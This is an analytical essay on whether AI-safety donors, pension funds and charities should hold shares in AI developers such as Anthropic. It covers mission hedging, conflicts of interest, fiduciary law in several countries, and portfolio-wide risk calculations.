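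But the buyers' money went to FTX's estate, so it did not pay for safety research at Anthropic, the lab they admired, or help it train a larger model. A couple of other foundations had pulled out because they doubted that the investment would have any impact, and asked why such a rich company needed their money.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funded Anthropic directly by investing in its first large funding round in 2021. Both have also donated heavily to AI safety work. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety. He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money elsewhere. His other two arguments amount to a case for mission hedging: he can give more when he is richer, and his donations matter more if AI advances quickly.

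The first point only partly supports Tallinn's case. If venture capitalists would have put in the same money, his investment did little to speed up AI, but it also did little to help a more careful lab exist. The remaining benefits are the money he can give away and any influence he gained. Critics say that early support from people known for worrying about AI may have helped Anthropic recruit. Tallinn thinks this is plausible but unclear, and accepts that it is hard to know whether such investments do more good than harm.

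Many people who worry about AI now think that backing Anthropic was a mistake. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed" (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Anthropic replied that it wants to start a "race to the top on safety", in which labs compete to be careful. On the day of the listing, *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin 2026) reported on a statement against Anthropic signed by Nobel and Turing prize winners, among others. Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, also signed it, so the signatories cannot all have objected to Anthropic for speeding up AI development.

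Anthropic is spending as if it were in a race. Its IPO filing disclosed $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei compared recent progress to going from 60 miles an hour to being able to drive at 200, and said the company might choose 90.

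Funding Anthropic could be a mistake even if it is the most careful lab. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careless lab leads the industry and 6% if a careful one does. An investment that makes the careful lab one percentage point more likely to lead lowers the overall risk by 0.04 points. If the same money also makes every lab hurry, and that adds more than 0.04 points, the investment does net harm. Nobody can measure either effect nearly that precisely, so the case for funding the safest lab is much weaker than the evidence that it is safer than its rivals.

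### Keeping a voice

Investors who sell all their shares lose their vote and their right to file shareholder proposals, but a small holding is enough to keep both. An investor could sell 99% of a large AI holding and still speak at the annual meeting. Roth Tran points out that filing a proposal takes so little stock that shareholder activism cannot justify a sizeable investment. Even today's $25,000 threshold is trivial for a foundation.

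A larger stake may get an investor more meetings with managers, and it makes a threat to sell more serious. Neither gives an investor much influence at a company whose founders control the votes and whose shares are in high demand. The three philanthropies made no special agreement with Anthropic about its conduct, and Mike Kubzansky, Omidyar Network's chief executive, said they were "under no illusions" about their influence. His main request was for companies using AI to give their workers a say in its use, rather than for Anthropic to slow down.

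Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, which gave him far better access than any ordinary shareholder. In November 2026 he told The New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine 2026) reproduces much of the report. Moskovitz may have helped make Anthropic more careful, but the company was evidently still moving faster than he wanted.

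### Profiting from a wrong

Some people would object to all these reasons on principle, because they think no one should profit from a grave wrong, even if selling the shares would change nothing. Stephen Heintz, president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, said it was "morally contradictory" to lead philanthropic efforts against climate change while investing in fossil fuels, according to Capital Research Center's *The Private Investments of Private Foundations*. Someone who believes that AI labs are gambling with everyone's lives could say the same about a safety charity that owns Anthropic shares. The objection has little force for an investor who thinks the labs are taking reasonable risks, because that investor doesn't think the labs are committing a grave wrong.

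Roth Tran discusses a 1987 paper on the ethics of investing in which William Irvine rejected the rule that nobody should benefit from other people's wrongdoing. A surgeon who treats stabbing victims, for example, earns money because of crimes but does nothing wrong. Irvine took more seriously the principle that people should not enable others to do wrong. He also rejected the excuse that one person's purchase is too small to matter, because an act can be objectionable if everyone doing it would cause problems.

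Consequentialists reply that owning the shares is acceptable if it does more good than harm. If a safety charity sells, the buyer will probably keep the gains, whereas the charity would have spent them on reducing the danger. Roth Tran thinks mission hedging also passes Irvine's test. Even if every foundation with the same mission bought the shares, together they would probably own too little to help the company, and they could agree on a limit if necessary.

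That reply works better for listed shares than for a young company's first funding rounds, where a few like-minded investors can supply much of the money. It also depends on the investor giving the gains away. It will not persuade someone who thinks owning part of a harmful business is wrong whatever good comes of it.

But selling does not fully satisfy the objection either. An investor who sells Anthropic shares after a 50-fold rise has already made that profit, and any further gains go to the buyer. Giving the gains away addresses the objection more directly. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman said they did this so that they would not personally profit from selling it.

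### Funders and researchers with a stake

Owning shares can affect people's judgement even if they intend to give the shares away. Suppose a safety researcher with $2 million of Anthropic stock is deciding whether to support a pause in AI development that would reduce the stock's value by 30%, or $600,000. The researcher might sincerely conclude that a pause was impractical, but no one, including the researcher, could be sure that the money had not influenced that conclusion.

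Mission hedging creates a conflict of interest by design. Roth Tran warns that staff whose salaries come from an endowment invested in a harmful company might fight that company less hard. A safety charity that owns AI shares has the most money when the labs advance quickly, and a successful campaign to slow them down would shrink its budget. The charity may accept that loss if it then has less to do, but its employees would still need jobs.

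Anthropic's listing could spread the problem well beyond the charities that own shares. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the shares the company's co-founders have pledged to give away were worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Every $1 fall in the share price cuts that sum by about $1.3 billion. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and will match some employees' donations. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of this giving depends on the share price and that donors can withdraw their pledges. Safety groups hoping for some of the money therefore have a reason not to offend the donors or call for anything that would make them poorer.

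Some people avoid the conflict by not investing. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour. He also did not want to signal approval of its plans or help with work that he thought made a catastrophe more likely.

Donors who hold AI shares can disclose them, so that others can judge their advice with that in mind. Moving the shares to a charity removes the donor's personal profit, but the charity's budget still depends on the company. Selling the shares removes the conflict of interest but also gives up the hedge.

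Roth Tran suggests that an anti-tobacco foundation could hedge with shares in a related medical device company instead of a cigarette maker. A donor worried about AI might similarly buy shares in companies that supply electricity to data centres. The donor would then have no reason to favour a particular lab, but would still lose money if all the labs agreed to slow down.

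## What the law requires of fund managers

A philanthropist can sell or keep AI shares for any reason, but people who manage other people's money owe a fiduciary duty to act loyally and prudently for the savers, pensioners or charities they serve. In most countries they may sell an AI company's shares if they have good grounds to expect a loss. Whether they may sell because they think the company is doing wrong depends on the country and the kind of fund.

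### Why the reason matters

Loyalty is about whose interests a manager serves, and prudence is about how carefully the manager decides. Trustees who sold a pension fund's AI shares to please the employer's chief executive would be disloyal even if the sale made money. If they sold after reading one alarming article, they might be loyal but would not be prudent.

Courts judge trustees on what they knew and did at the time, so a lawful decision can still turn out badly. A trustee who studies Anthropic's prospectus, takes advice and declines the shares does not breach any duty just because the price later rises.

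Most legal disputes about ethical investing depend on why the trustees considered a particular factor. For example, an AI lab's weak security is a financial factor (lawyers often say "pecuniary") if the trustees think a theft of the lab's models would lead to lawsuits and lower the lab's value. It is a non-financial factor if they object to the danger to the public and would sell even if the company were sure to prosper. Many trustees will have both concerns at once, which makes the law difficult to apply.

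The fear of human extinction is a poor financial reason for a pension fund to sell its shares in AI companies, because the fund's members would not be alive to benefit if extinction happened. Trustees who want a financial case for selling have to rely on smaller events, such as an accident that leads to lawsuits, a government ban on a product, or a company's own decision to slow down.

### US company pensions and the Labor Department's changing rules

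The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers most private-sector pension plans in the United States. These include 401(k) plans, in which employees save through a menu of funds that a committee at their employer usually chooses. The people in charge of a plan must act with the care of a prudent person familiar with such matters, and "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries" (Martin, Amert and colleagues, 2026, *Spence v. American Airlines*). If they breach these duties, they may have to repay the plan's losses with their own money.

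In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that the benefits a plan exists to provide are financial. A fiduciary therefore can't count a safer world as a benefit to members, even though they would be safer in it.

ERISA has no specific provisions on environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors, and the Labor Department has changed its interpretation of the law with almost every change of president. Its *Financial Factors in Selecting Plan Investments* (2020), issued at the end of the first Trump administration, required fiduciaries to choose investments on financial grounds alone. They could use another factor to break a tie between investments, but they had to explain in writing how it was consistent with members' financial interests, according to *DOL’s Final Rule on Investment Duties of ERISA Fiduciaries*.

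The Biden administration declined to enforce that rule and replaced it in November 2022. Under the 2022 rule, a fiduciary may consider ESG factors that affect risk and return. If two investments serve the plan's financial interests equally well, the fiduciary may choose the one with other benefits and no longer has to write a special explanation. The fiduciary still may not accept a lower return or more risk to obtain those benefits.

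Twenty-five states sued to stop the 2022 rule, and Congress voted to repeal it, but President Biden vetoed the repeal. A federal judge in Texas upheld the rule twice, most recently in February 2025. Three months later, the Trump administration told an appeals court that it would rewrite the rule, according to PLANSPONSOR's *DOL's Replacement ESG Rule Reaches White House*.

The Labor Department published its proposed replacement in late November 2026. Almazora reports that the proposal would remove the tiebreaker, along with a provision that let employers consider workers' wishes when choosing a menu of funds (*DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*, 2026). An official expected fiduciaries to find ESG funds appropriate "very rarely". The main trade association for fund managers welcomed the proposal, while the shareholder group As You Sow expressed "deep concern"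 in *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026).

The public can comment until late January 2027, so the 2022 rule was still in force in early December 2026. A committee that used the rule's tiebreaker to drop an AI company would comply with the rule, but it would risk scrutiny from the Department, which considers the tiebreaker a mistake.

In April 2026 the Department issued guidance under which a fiduciary who votes shares to promote legislation, regulation or public policy breaches the duty of loyalty, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). If a proxy adviser does this for a plan, the plan's fiduciaries can share the liability if they failed to monitor the adviser. A company pension plan could still vote for a report on a lab's security if it expected the report to protect the value of its shares, but it could not safely cast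 the same vote to build support for AI regulation.

None of this guidance binds the courts. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, which weakened the 2022 rule and will equally weaken its replacement. A new statute would be more durable. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to write a financial-only standard into ERISA, according to PLANADVISER's *White House Reviews DOL's Alternate ESG Rule*, but the bill had stalled in the Senate by the summer.

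These rules change little for most people with a 401(k). In a survey Almazora cites, about 5% of plans offered an ESG fund in 2025, and those funds held less than 1% of plan assets on average. The administration is separately trying to make it easier for 401(k) plans to offer private equity, which could affect more savers by giving them stakes in private AI labs.

### Spence v. American Airlines

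The leading case on ESG and ERISA is about voting shares rather than selling them. American Airlines offered its employees ordinary index funds run by BlackRock, which managed about $11 billion of the plan's assets at the end of 2022. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued in 2023 on behalf of the plan's members. He argued that BlackRock had voted the funds' shares to pursue climate and social goals, and that the airline should have stopped it.

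Judge Reed O'Connor ruled partly for each side in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025). He found that the airline had been prudent, because prudence depends on what other fiduciaries do, and nearly all of them leave voting to their fund managers. He called this result "shocking" and complained that an "incestuous" industry had set its own standard.

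But O'Connor also ruled that the airline had been disloyal. Loyalty depends on why a fiduciary acted, regardless of what other companies do. BlackRock owned 5% of American's shares and had financed about $400 million of the airline's debt. One employee oversaw both the plan's fund managers and the airline's financial relationship with BlackRock. He testified that BlackRock had sent the quarterly confirmations of its voting its contract required, but later admitted that it had not. O'Connor concluded that the airline had failed to supervise BlackRock because it wanted to please an important investor and shared BlackRock's climate goals.

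O'Connor illustrated the difference between financial and non-financial reasons with a profitable company that has few women or minorities among its executives. A fund manager may properly sell the shares because sound analysis suggests that the lack of diversity will cost shareholders money, but not out of a belief in diversity, which is a non-financial goal. The manager also needs a "sound basis" for calling a reason financial, so adding "and it might hurt the share price" to a moral objection isn't enough.

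Another of O'Connor's examples is more troubling for investors who want AI to slow down. A fund manager opposes an oil company's plan to produce more oil, which would make the company much more money, because the manager wants to limit emissions. O'Connor treats this as a non-financial decision even if the manager also expects some financial benefit from producing less. By the same reasoning, voting to delay a profitable AI model because it might endanger the public would be a non-financial decision, even if the investor also feared lawsuits.

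Elsewhere in the opinion, O'Connor describes disloyalty as a decision "primarily motivated" by something other than members' interests. Under that test, an investor could also have a moral reason, as long as the main reason was financial. The example and the test give different answers for trustees with mixed motives, and O'Connor did not need to choose between them to decide the case.

In September 2025 O'Connor awarded no damages, because Spence had not proved that the plan had lost money, but he did issue an injunction. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Judgment* (2025) bars the airline from allowing votes or other stewardship on the plan's behalf for non-financial ends. It also requires the airline to add two independent members to its benefits committee for five years. Each year the committee must certify to the plan's members that it and its managers pursue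 only goals "based on provable financial performance".

The word "provable" could be hard to apply to AI, since nobody can prove the size of a risk that has never materialised. The airline asked O'Connor to replace the phrase with "financial risk/return criteria", according to October Three's *Texas district court orders remedies in American Airlines ESG/proxy voting litigation*. In February 2026 he refused to reconsider his rulings, but he clarified that the airline could comply by having managers make the promise in their contracts. He also awarded Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million, which gives other lawyers a reason to bring similar cases even if they cannot prove a loss.

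The decision does not bind other courts, and it depended heavily on the airline's ties to BlackRock, which most employers do not have to the same degree. When Martin and colleagues wrote in spring 2026, no other court had ruled on the substance of how ERISA applies to ESG investing. Victor Flatt, a law professor, told ESG Dive that O'Connor had presented legal questions as findings of fact. Appeals courts are more reluctant to overturn findings of fact than rulings on legal questions.

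O'Connor's finding that ESG investments often underperform by about 10% is also open to dispute. Almazora cites a Morgan Stanley analysis in which the median sustainable fund returned 4.9% in the first half of 2026, compared with 4% for traditional funds. Six months is a short period, and neither figure is much help in judging whether a fund would gain or lose by selling one AI company.

### State and city funds

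ERISA does not cover the pension funds of American states and cities. State law sets their trustees' duties, usually in similar terms. California's constitution, for example, puts the duty to members and their beneficiaries above any other duty. But a state legislature can also give its funds direct orders about what to own.

Some states forbid public funds from selling investments for ethical reasons. A Florida law in force since July 2023 requires state and local funds to invest on financial factors alone, and bars them from pursuing any "social, political, or ideological interests". A 2021 Texas law required state funds to sell their shares in financial companies that boycott the fossil fuel industry.

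Other states require public funds to divest from certain companies. In 2015, California ordered its two largest pension funds to sell their shares in companies that mine coal for power stations, and in 2021 Maine ordered its fund to divest from fossil fuels. Both laws let trustees keep the shares if selling would conflict with their fiduciary duties. Many states also restrict investment in companies that do business with Iran or Sudan. None of these laws is about AI safety, but they show that a legislature could require a public fund to divest over AI risk or forbid it from doing so.

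When no law requires them to act, public officials tend to give financial reasons for acting. Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, did so in 2020 when he announced plans to divest from fossil fuel companies, and Mark Levine did the same in his letter to Anthropic.

Members of traditional pension plans, which promise a fixed income, can find it hard to challenge the sale of investments in court. In 2024 a New York judge dismissed a lawsuit over the city pension funds' divestment from fossil fuels because the employees who sued would receive the same pensions however the investments performed. The US Supreme Court had reached a similar conclusion about company pensions in *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), although the Labor Department can still sue over company plans. American Airlines' plan was different because its members' savings rise and fall with the market.

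### American endowments

Most American universities and charities follow the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a model law from 2006 that every state except Pennsylvania has adopted. It requires those who invest an endowment to act in good faith and with ordinary prudence. Unlike ERISA fiduciaries, they must also consider the institution's charitable purposes, including any "special relationship or special value" an asset has to those purposes.

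A charity that works on AI safety could use this provision to justify either selling its shares in a lab whose conduct it opposes or keeping them as a mission hedge. The act does not specify how much return a charity may give up for either purpose. In 2015 the US tax authority said that private foundations could consider the link between an investment and their charitable purposes, and did not have to seek the highest return. A university with general educational aims would find it harder to show that link than a safety charity would.

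State attorneys general enforce these duties, but students and donors usually cannot. In 2016 a Massachusetts appeals court ruled that Harvard students had no right to sue to force the university to sell its fossil fuel shares.

### English pension schemes

The starting point in England is *Cowan v Scargill*, decided in 1984 but usually dated by lawyers to its publication in 1985. The coal miners' pension scheme had ten trustees, five of them from the miners' union. The union trustees, led by Arthur Scargill, refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped adding to its overseas investments, withdrew from those it had and stayed out of energy industries that competed with coal. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled that they had breached their duties. Trustees must act in the best interests of the scheme's members, and when the scheme's purpose is to provide money, that normally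 means their best financial interests.

Megarry left a narrow exception. For example, if all the members held strict moral views about alcohol, they might not consider a larger pension from brewery investments a benefit. The members of a large pension scheme are unlikely to all agree about AI, so this exception would rarely help its trustees.

In 2014 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law in England and Wales, proposed a more practical test. Trustees may act on a non-financial concern if:

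- they have good reason to think that members would share it, and
- the decision does not risk significant financial harm to the fund.

The UK Supreme Court referred to this test with approval in a 2020 case about local government pensions. Members do not have to be unanimous. It may be enough if most object to an investment and the rest have no strong opinion, but trustees should be cautious if members are clearly divided. The Law Commission thought trustees could sometimes assume that members agree, and gave the example of cluster bombs, which are banned by treaty. Trustees who object to an AI lab cannot cite a similar ban, so they would probably need to ask their members.

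Many people who say they worry about AI would still want their pension fund to own shares in the companies that build it. Trustees running a survey would therefore learn more by asking members whether they would accept a slightly smaller pension in return for selling those shares.

The two-part test does not apply to financial factors, which trustees should consider whatever members think of them. Since October 2019, regulations have required most schemes with at least 100 members to explain in a written statement how they take account of financially material considerations, including ESG factors, and how far, if at all, they consider members' ethical views. In 2024 the Financial Markets Law Committee, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a paper on climate change that supports taking account of financial risks that are hard to quantify. That approach suits trustees worried about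 AI better than a standard of "provable" performance. In December 2025 the pensions minister, Torsten Bell, promised legislation that would let the government issue statutory guidance on trustees' investment duties.

### English charities

A charity has a purpose beyond making money for its members, so its trustees have more freedom in how they invest. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the trustees of two charities that worked largely on environmental protection asked the High Court to approve a policy of excluding investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement. The trustees said this policy would rule out more than half of all listed companies.

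The court approved the policy. It held that trustees may exclude investments they reasonably believe conflict with the charity's purposes, as long as they weigh how serious the conflict is against the likely financial cost. They may also consider whether an investment would drive away donors or damage the charity's reputation. But the judge warned trustees to be careful about making investment decisions on purely moral grounds, because a charity's supporters and beneficiaries can reasonably disagree about morality. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, revised its guidance in 2023 to reflect the judgment.

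### The European Union and Australia

A 2016 European Union directive sets a "prudent person rule" for workplace pension funds, which must invest in the best long-term interests of their members as a whole and spread their risks. Member states must allow funds to consider the long-term effects of their investments on environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors, but the directive neither requires funds to act on those effects nor specifies how much return they may sacrifice.

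Australia has the best-known case against a fund for doing too little about a risk. Mark McVeigh, a member of the Retail Employees Superannuation Trust (REST), sued it in 2018 and later argued that it had failed to manage the financial risks of climate change. The two sides settled in November 2020, just before the trial, so the court never decided whether the fund had broken the law. REST acknowledged that climate change was "a material, direct and current financial risk" and agreed to measure and report its exposure. Since July 2021, Australian law has required trustees to act in members' best *financial* interests and to prove that they did if challenged. This strengthens a case like McVeigh's but makes it harder for trustees to sell investments on ethical grounds.

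### Selling a 3% holding

Suppose a $10 billion fund invested entirely in shares has 3% of its assets, or $300 million, in a listed AI developer. The company warns that its technology could cause a catastrophe, and the trustees want to sell.

The warning alone does not show that the shares are a bad investment, because other investors have read it too. Suppose the trustees' adviser estimates a 10% chance that an accident or new regulation will cut the share price by 80%. The expected loss is 8% of the holding, or $24 million. If the adviser thinks the price already reflects half of that loss, the shares are overpriced by about $12 million, and the trustees have a financial reason to sell. If the price reflects all of it, the risk gives them no such reason, though they may still want to reduce a large holding to spread their risks.

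Selling could also cost money. If the shares outperformed their replacements by 2 percentage points a year, the fund's annual return would be 0.06 points lower, or $6 million less in the first year. If the shares doubled in value while the replacements stayed flat, the fund would miss a $300 million gain.

What trustees may do depends on the type of fund and on whether they are acting to avoid a loss, to protect reputation or for reasons of conscience. The table gives the legal position in early December 2026.

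| Type of fund | Expected loss | Reputation | Conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company pension plan | May sell | May sell if a scandal would hurt the shares, but not to improve the employer's image | No, except perhaps to break a genuine tie while the 2022 rule lasts |
| US public fund | May sell | Usually the same as a company plan | Only if state law allows or requires it; not in Florida |
| English pension scheme | May sell | May sell if a scandal would hurt the shares; otherwise the two-part test applies | Yes, if members would probably agree and the cost is not significant |
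| English charity | May sell | Yes, including to avoid losing donors | Yes, if the company's work conflicts with the charity's purposes; otherwise with caution |

The committee of a US company plan should get the financial analysis before it decides, and keep a record of the analysis, the alternatives it considered and what it bought instead. ERISA does not prescribe a form for these records, but a committee without them would struggle to prove that it had been careful. If the employer is a customer or partner of the AI company, the staff who manage that relationship should stay out of the decision.

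Informal messages can matter as much as meeting minutes as evidence. In the American Airlines case, O'Connor cited an email among company officials with an attached article called "How to Make Your 401(k) a Little Less Evil". A committee member would create similar evidence by writing to colleagues that an AI lab was gambling with everyone's lives and only then asking for a financial review. The honest approach for trustees with mixed motives is to sell the shares only if the financial case alone would justify it.

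Trustees of a public fund need to start with their state's law. A Florida board would need much the same financial record as a company plan. In a state that had ordered its funds to sell, the board would instead have to record whether selling was consistent with its duties to members. Public boards generally hold open meetings, so opponents of a sale could quote whatever the trustees said there.

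An English pension scheme that sold shares on grounds of conscience would need evidence of its members' views and an estimate of the cost. For a single company, the cost would probably be small enough to justify. If the company made up 3% of the fund and returned 2 percentage points a year more than the investments that replaced it, the fund would earn 0.06 points less each year. After 30 years, a saver who would otherwise have earned 6% a year would have about 1.7% less. Excluding an AI sector that made up 30% of the fund would be much harder to justify, because the same 2-point gap would leave the saver with about 16% less. The trustees would also have to take written advice and consult the employer before revising their investment statement. Most schemes leave individual trades to a professional manager, so in practice the trustees would change the manager's instructions.

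Trustees of an English charity who sell its shares in an AI company should record how the company's work conflicts with the charity's purposes, how much the sale might cost and what advice they took. A charity that works to prevent technological disasters could easily show such a conflict. A donkey sanctuary would probably need a financial reason to sell, or evidence that keeping the shares would drive donors away.

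### Could ignoring AI risk be a breach?

Trustees who want to keep their AI shares might also worry about lawsuits. If an AI company's shares collapsed after a disaster, members could argue that the trustees should have foreseen it.

They would have some good arguments. Anthropic described existential risks in its prospectus, so a trustee who owned the shares could hardly claim not to have been warned. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that fiduciaries have a continuing duty to monitor a plan's investments and remove imprudent ones. English trustees must have a policy on financially material risks, and it would be strange for that policy to ignore the main danger described by a company that was one of their largest holdings. American fiduciaries must also diversify, so a fund with a fifth of its assets in AI companies would need a good explanation if it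 had never discussed risks that could affect all of them at once.

But the trustees would probably have the stronger argument, at least in the United States. In *Dudenhoeffer*, the Supreme Court held that, without special circumstances, it is generally implausible to claim that fiduciaries should have realised from public information that the market had overpriced a company's shares. The case involved a plan that owned its own employer's shares, but the reasoning applies well to warnings in a public prospectus.

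O'Connor's ruling on prudence would help these trustees too, because almost every large fund owns AI companies. Members would also have to show that a proper review would have led the trustees to sell before the price fell, and many careful investors have looked at the same risks and kept their shares.

No court appears to have ruled on whether ignoring AI risk breaches fiduciary duty. The nearest cases concern climate change and coal, and pension plan members have mostly lost them. In 2017 a federal court in Missouri dismissed a claim that a retirement plan for employees of the coal company Peabody Energy should have dropped the company's shares as the industry declined. In 2023 the English Court of Appeal refused to let two members of the main university pension scheme sue the directors of its trustee company over matters including the scheme's fossil fuel investments, partly because the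 members had not shown that these investments had caused the company a loss.

A claim that trustees never considered AI risk is therefore more likely to succeed than a claim that they should have sold their shares. Trustees can protect themselves fairly easily by discussing the risk with their adviser once a year and recording why they kept the shares. If most large funds start doing this, the rest will find it harder to defend themselves by citing common practice.

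## When a company's risk threatens the whole portfolio

A fund that sells its AI shares avoids a fall in their price, but it still owns the other companies that an AI disaster could damage. If an AI system disabled payment networks for a month, the fund would lose money on its banks, shops and airlines. For an investor that owns shares in almost every company, the harm one company does to the others can matter more than that company's own profits.

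The term "universal owner" for such an investor dates from the 1990s. Robert Monks and Nell Minow argued in 1996 that pension funds could care about pollution and job training, concerns that the owner of a single company might feel unable to afford. In *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), James Hawley and Andrew Williams outlined an agenda in which universal owners would have growing influence on public policy.

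In *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2022) bases the argument on standard portfolio theory. An index fund gains little when Burger King improves its restaurants, because many of the new customers come from McDonald's, which the fund also owns. Diversification cancels out risks of that kind, but it doesn't protect against a shock to the whole economy. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, investors lost money on almost everything else they owned. Gordon therefore thinks index funds should worry less about how well each company performs and more about preventing such shocks. If activist investors wanted a very large bank to take bigger risks, for example, an index fund might do better to support the bank's cautious managers.

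Altiorem's *Making the case*, a summary of a report for universal owners, says that market-wide factors explain 75% to 94% of the variation in a portfolio's returns. But shareholders can't control many of those factors, such as interest rates, so the figure does not show how much universal owners can achieve.

In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2021) considers what would happen if BlackRock forced Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40% and their shares fell by 20%. BlackRock's holdings in the two companies would lose $6.3 billion. Using a well-known economic model of climate change, Condon estimates that the cuts would prevent $9.7 billion of damage to BlackRock's portfolio, so it would gain overall. Condon calls the example an oversimplification. Gordon notes that other oil producers might replace the lost output, in which case BlackRock would bear the loss without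 getting much of the benefit.

The same objection can apply to AI. Gordon points out that one bank's failure can cause a financial crisis, whereas no single company can cause a climate shock. A frontier developer is like the bank if its next model could cause a disaster that would not otherwise happen, but more like Exxon if a rival would release an equally dangerous model a few months later.

### When a fund gains from a safety measure

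Suppose a safety measure would reduce an AI developer's value by 10%, while a disaster would reduce the value of everything else in the fund by 30%. If w is the share of the fund invested in the developer, and d is the amount by which the measure cuts the probability of a disaster, the fund gains on average when:

**d × 30% × (1 − w) > 10% × w**

If the fund has 4% of its assets in the developer, the measure costs it 0.4% of its value. A disaster would cost the fund 28.8%, so the measure is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of disaster by more than about 1.4 percentage points.

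If every AI company had to adopt the measure and the fund had 30% of its money in them, the measure would cost 3% of the fund. The fund would also have less in the rest of its portfolio to protect. The reduction in the chance of a disaster needed to justify the measure would rise to about 14 percentage points, so a fund that put that chance at 10% could not justify the measure even if it removed the danger completely.

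These figures exclude what the AI companies themselves would lose in a disaster. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that they would lose 80% of their value.

| Share of the fund in companies that pay for the measure | Cut in probability needed, ignoring those companies' losses in a disaster | Cut needed if a disaster would also cost them 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
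| 4% | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 3.7 points | 2.9 points |
| 30% | 14.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 100% | No cut is enough | 12.5 points |

The argument gets weaker in both columns as AI takes up more of the portfolio, though more slowly in the second. Index funds cannot easily avoid this, because their AI holdings grow automatically as AI stock prices rise. Optimism about AI was the main driver of stock market gains in the year to September 2026, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026).

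The threshold also depends on the measure. If outside testing cost the developers only 1% of their value, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large. For a fund with 30% in AI, the required cut in probability would be at most 1.4 percentage points. Such a fund could sensibly vote for testing and against a long pause, which would also hurt chipmakers and data centre builders.

When only one developer takes a precaution, some of its customers may move to rivals that the fund also owns. If the rivals gained half of the value the developer lost, the threshold for the fund with 4% in the developer would fall from 1.4 points to about 0.7. But those customers would then be using the rivals' models, so a precaution that costs the fund less for this reason may also do little to reduce the danger.

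Condon's example and the table both compare average gains and losses, but Gordon's argument is about risk. Most savers would give up some expected return to avoid losing 30% of their pension. If savers are as risk-averse as in the earlier estimates of divestment's effects (γ = 3), the 1.4-point threshold falls below 1 point.

### Why funds may not act on the argument

Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, doubts that index funds will do much about climate change, partly because they cannot influence enough companies. Many emitters are private or have a dominant shareholder. Among the 253 listed coal, oil and gas companies Tallarita examined, those where insiders owned more than 5% of the shares made up two-thirds of the group by index weight.

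Universal owners have even less influence over the frontier developers. OpenAI is private, founders can outvote everyone else at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and Anthropic's public shares carry less than half the votes on general matters. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have no controlling founder, so index funds' votes count for more. These three companies supply the labs with chips, computing power and money, and could make some of that support depend on safety measures.

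A fund's financial interest is also narrower than society's. Tallarita calculates that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but provide only 8% of the revenues of companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. An AI-assisted epidemic that mostly killed people in those regions might barely affect the funds. Mass unemployment could benefit the funds for a while, if large companies saved more on wages than they lost in sales.

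Another of Tallarita's objections, that investors heavily discount distant benefits, is much weaker for AI. A fund that owned 1% of the world economy would pay $809 million in 2023 to prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2150 if it discounted the future at 2% a year, but only $2 million at 7%. Many people who fear an AI disaster expect it much sooner. If the same damage were ten years away, the fund would pay about $8.2 billion at 2% and $5.1 billion at 7%. Its share of the damage would be $10 billion, so discounting would reduce what it would pay by less than half at either rate.

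#### Who pays for the campaign

A fund that owns 5% of every company might pay the whole cost of a campaign but receive only 5% of the benefit to shareholders. Each fund would therefore prefer that another run the campaign.

Fund managers have even less incentive than their clients to campaign for lower risk. If a manager's clients own $10 trillion of shares, a campaign that cuts the chance of a 30% loss by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3 billion to them. A manager that charges 0.05% a year would earn only $1.5 million in annual fees on that $3 billion. The campaign would not help the manager attract customers either, because competing index funds would benefit just as much.

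Condon thinks investors can partly overcome this problem because they own similar portfolios. They can share the work through coalitions such as Climate Action 100+, which had 360 members with $34 trillion of assets by 2019. But Condon warns that investors who jointly restrict fossil fuel production can raise prices, much as a carbon tax would, while companies keep the extra revenue. Texas and other states have sued fund managers, accusing them of doing this with coal, and a coalition that asked every AI lab to slow down could face a similar lawsuit.

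Gordon suggests a cheaper approach, in which index funds mostly vote on proposals that other shareholders file. This is realistic given the funds' budgets, but it depends on another shareholder filing a proposal, and none seems to have filed one yet on loss of control over AI.

#### Conflicts between investors

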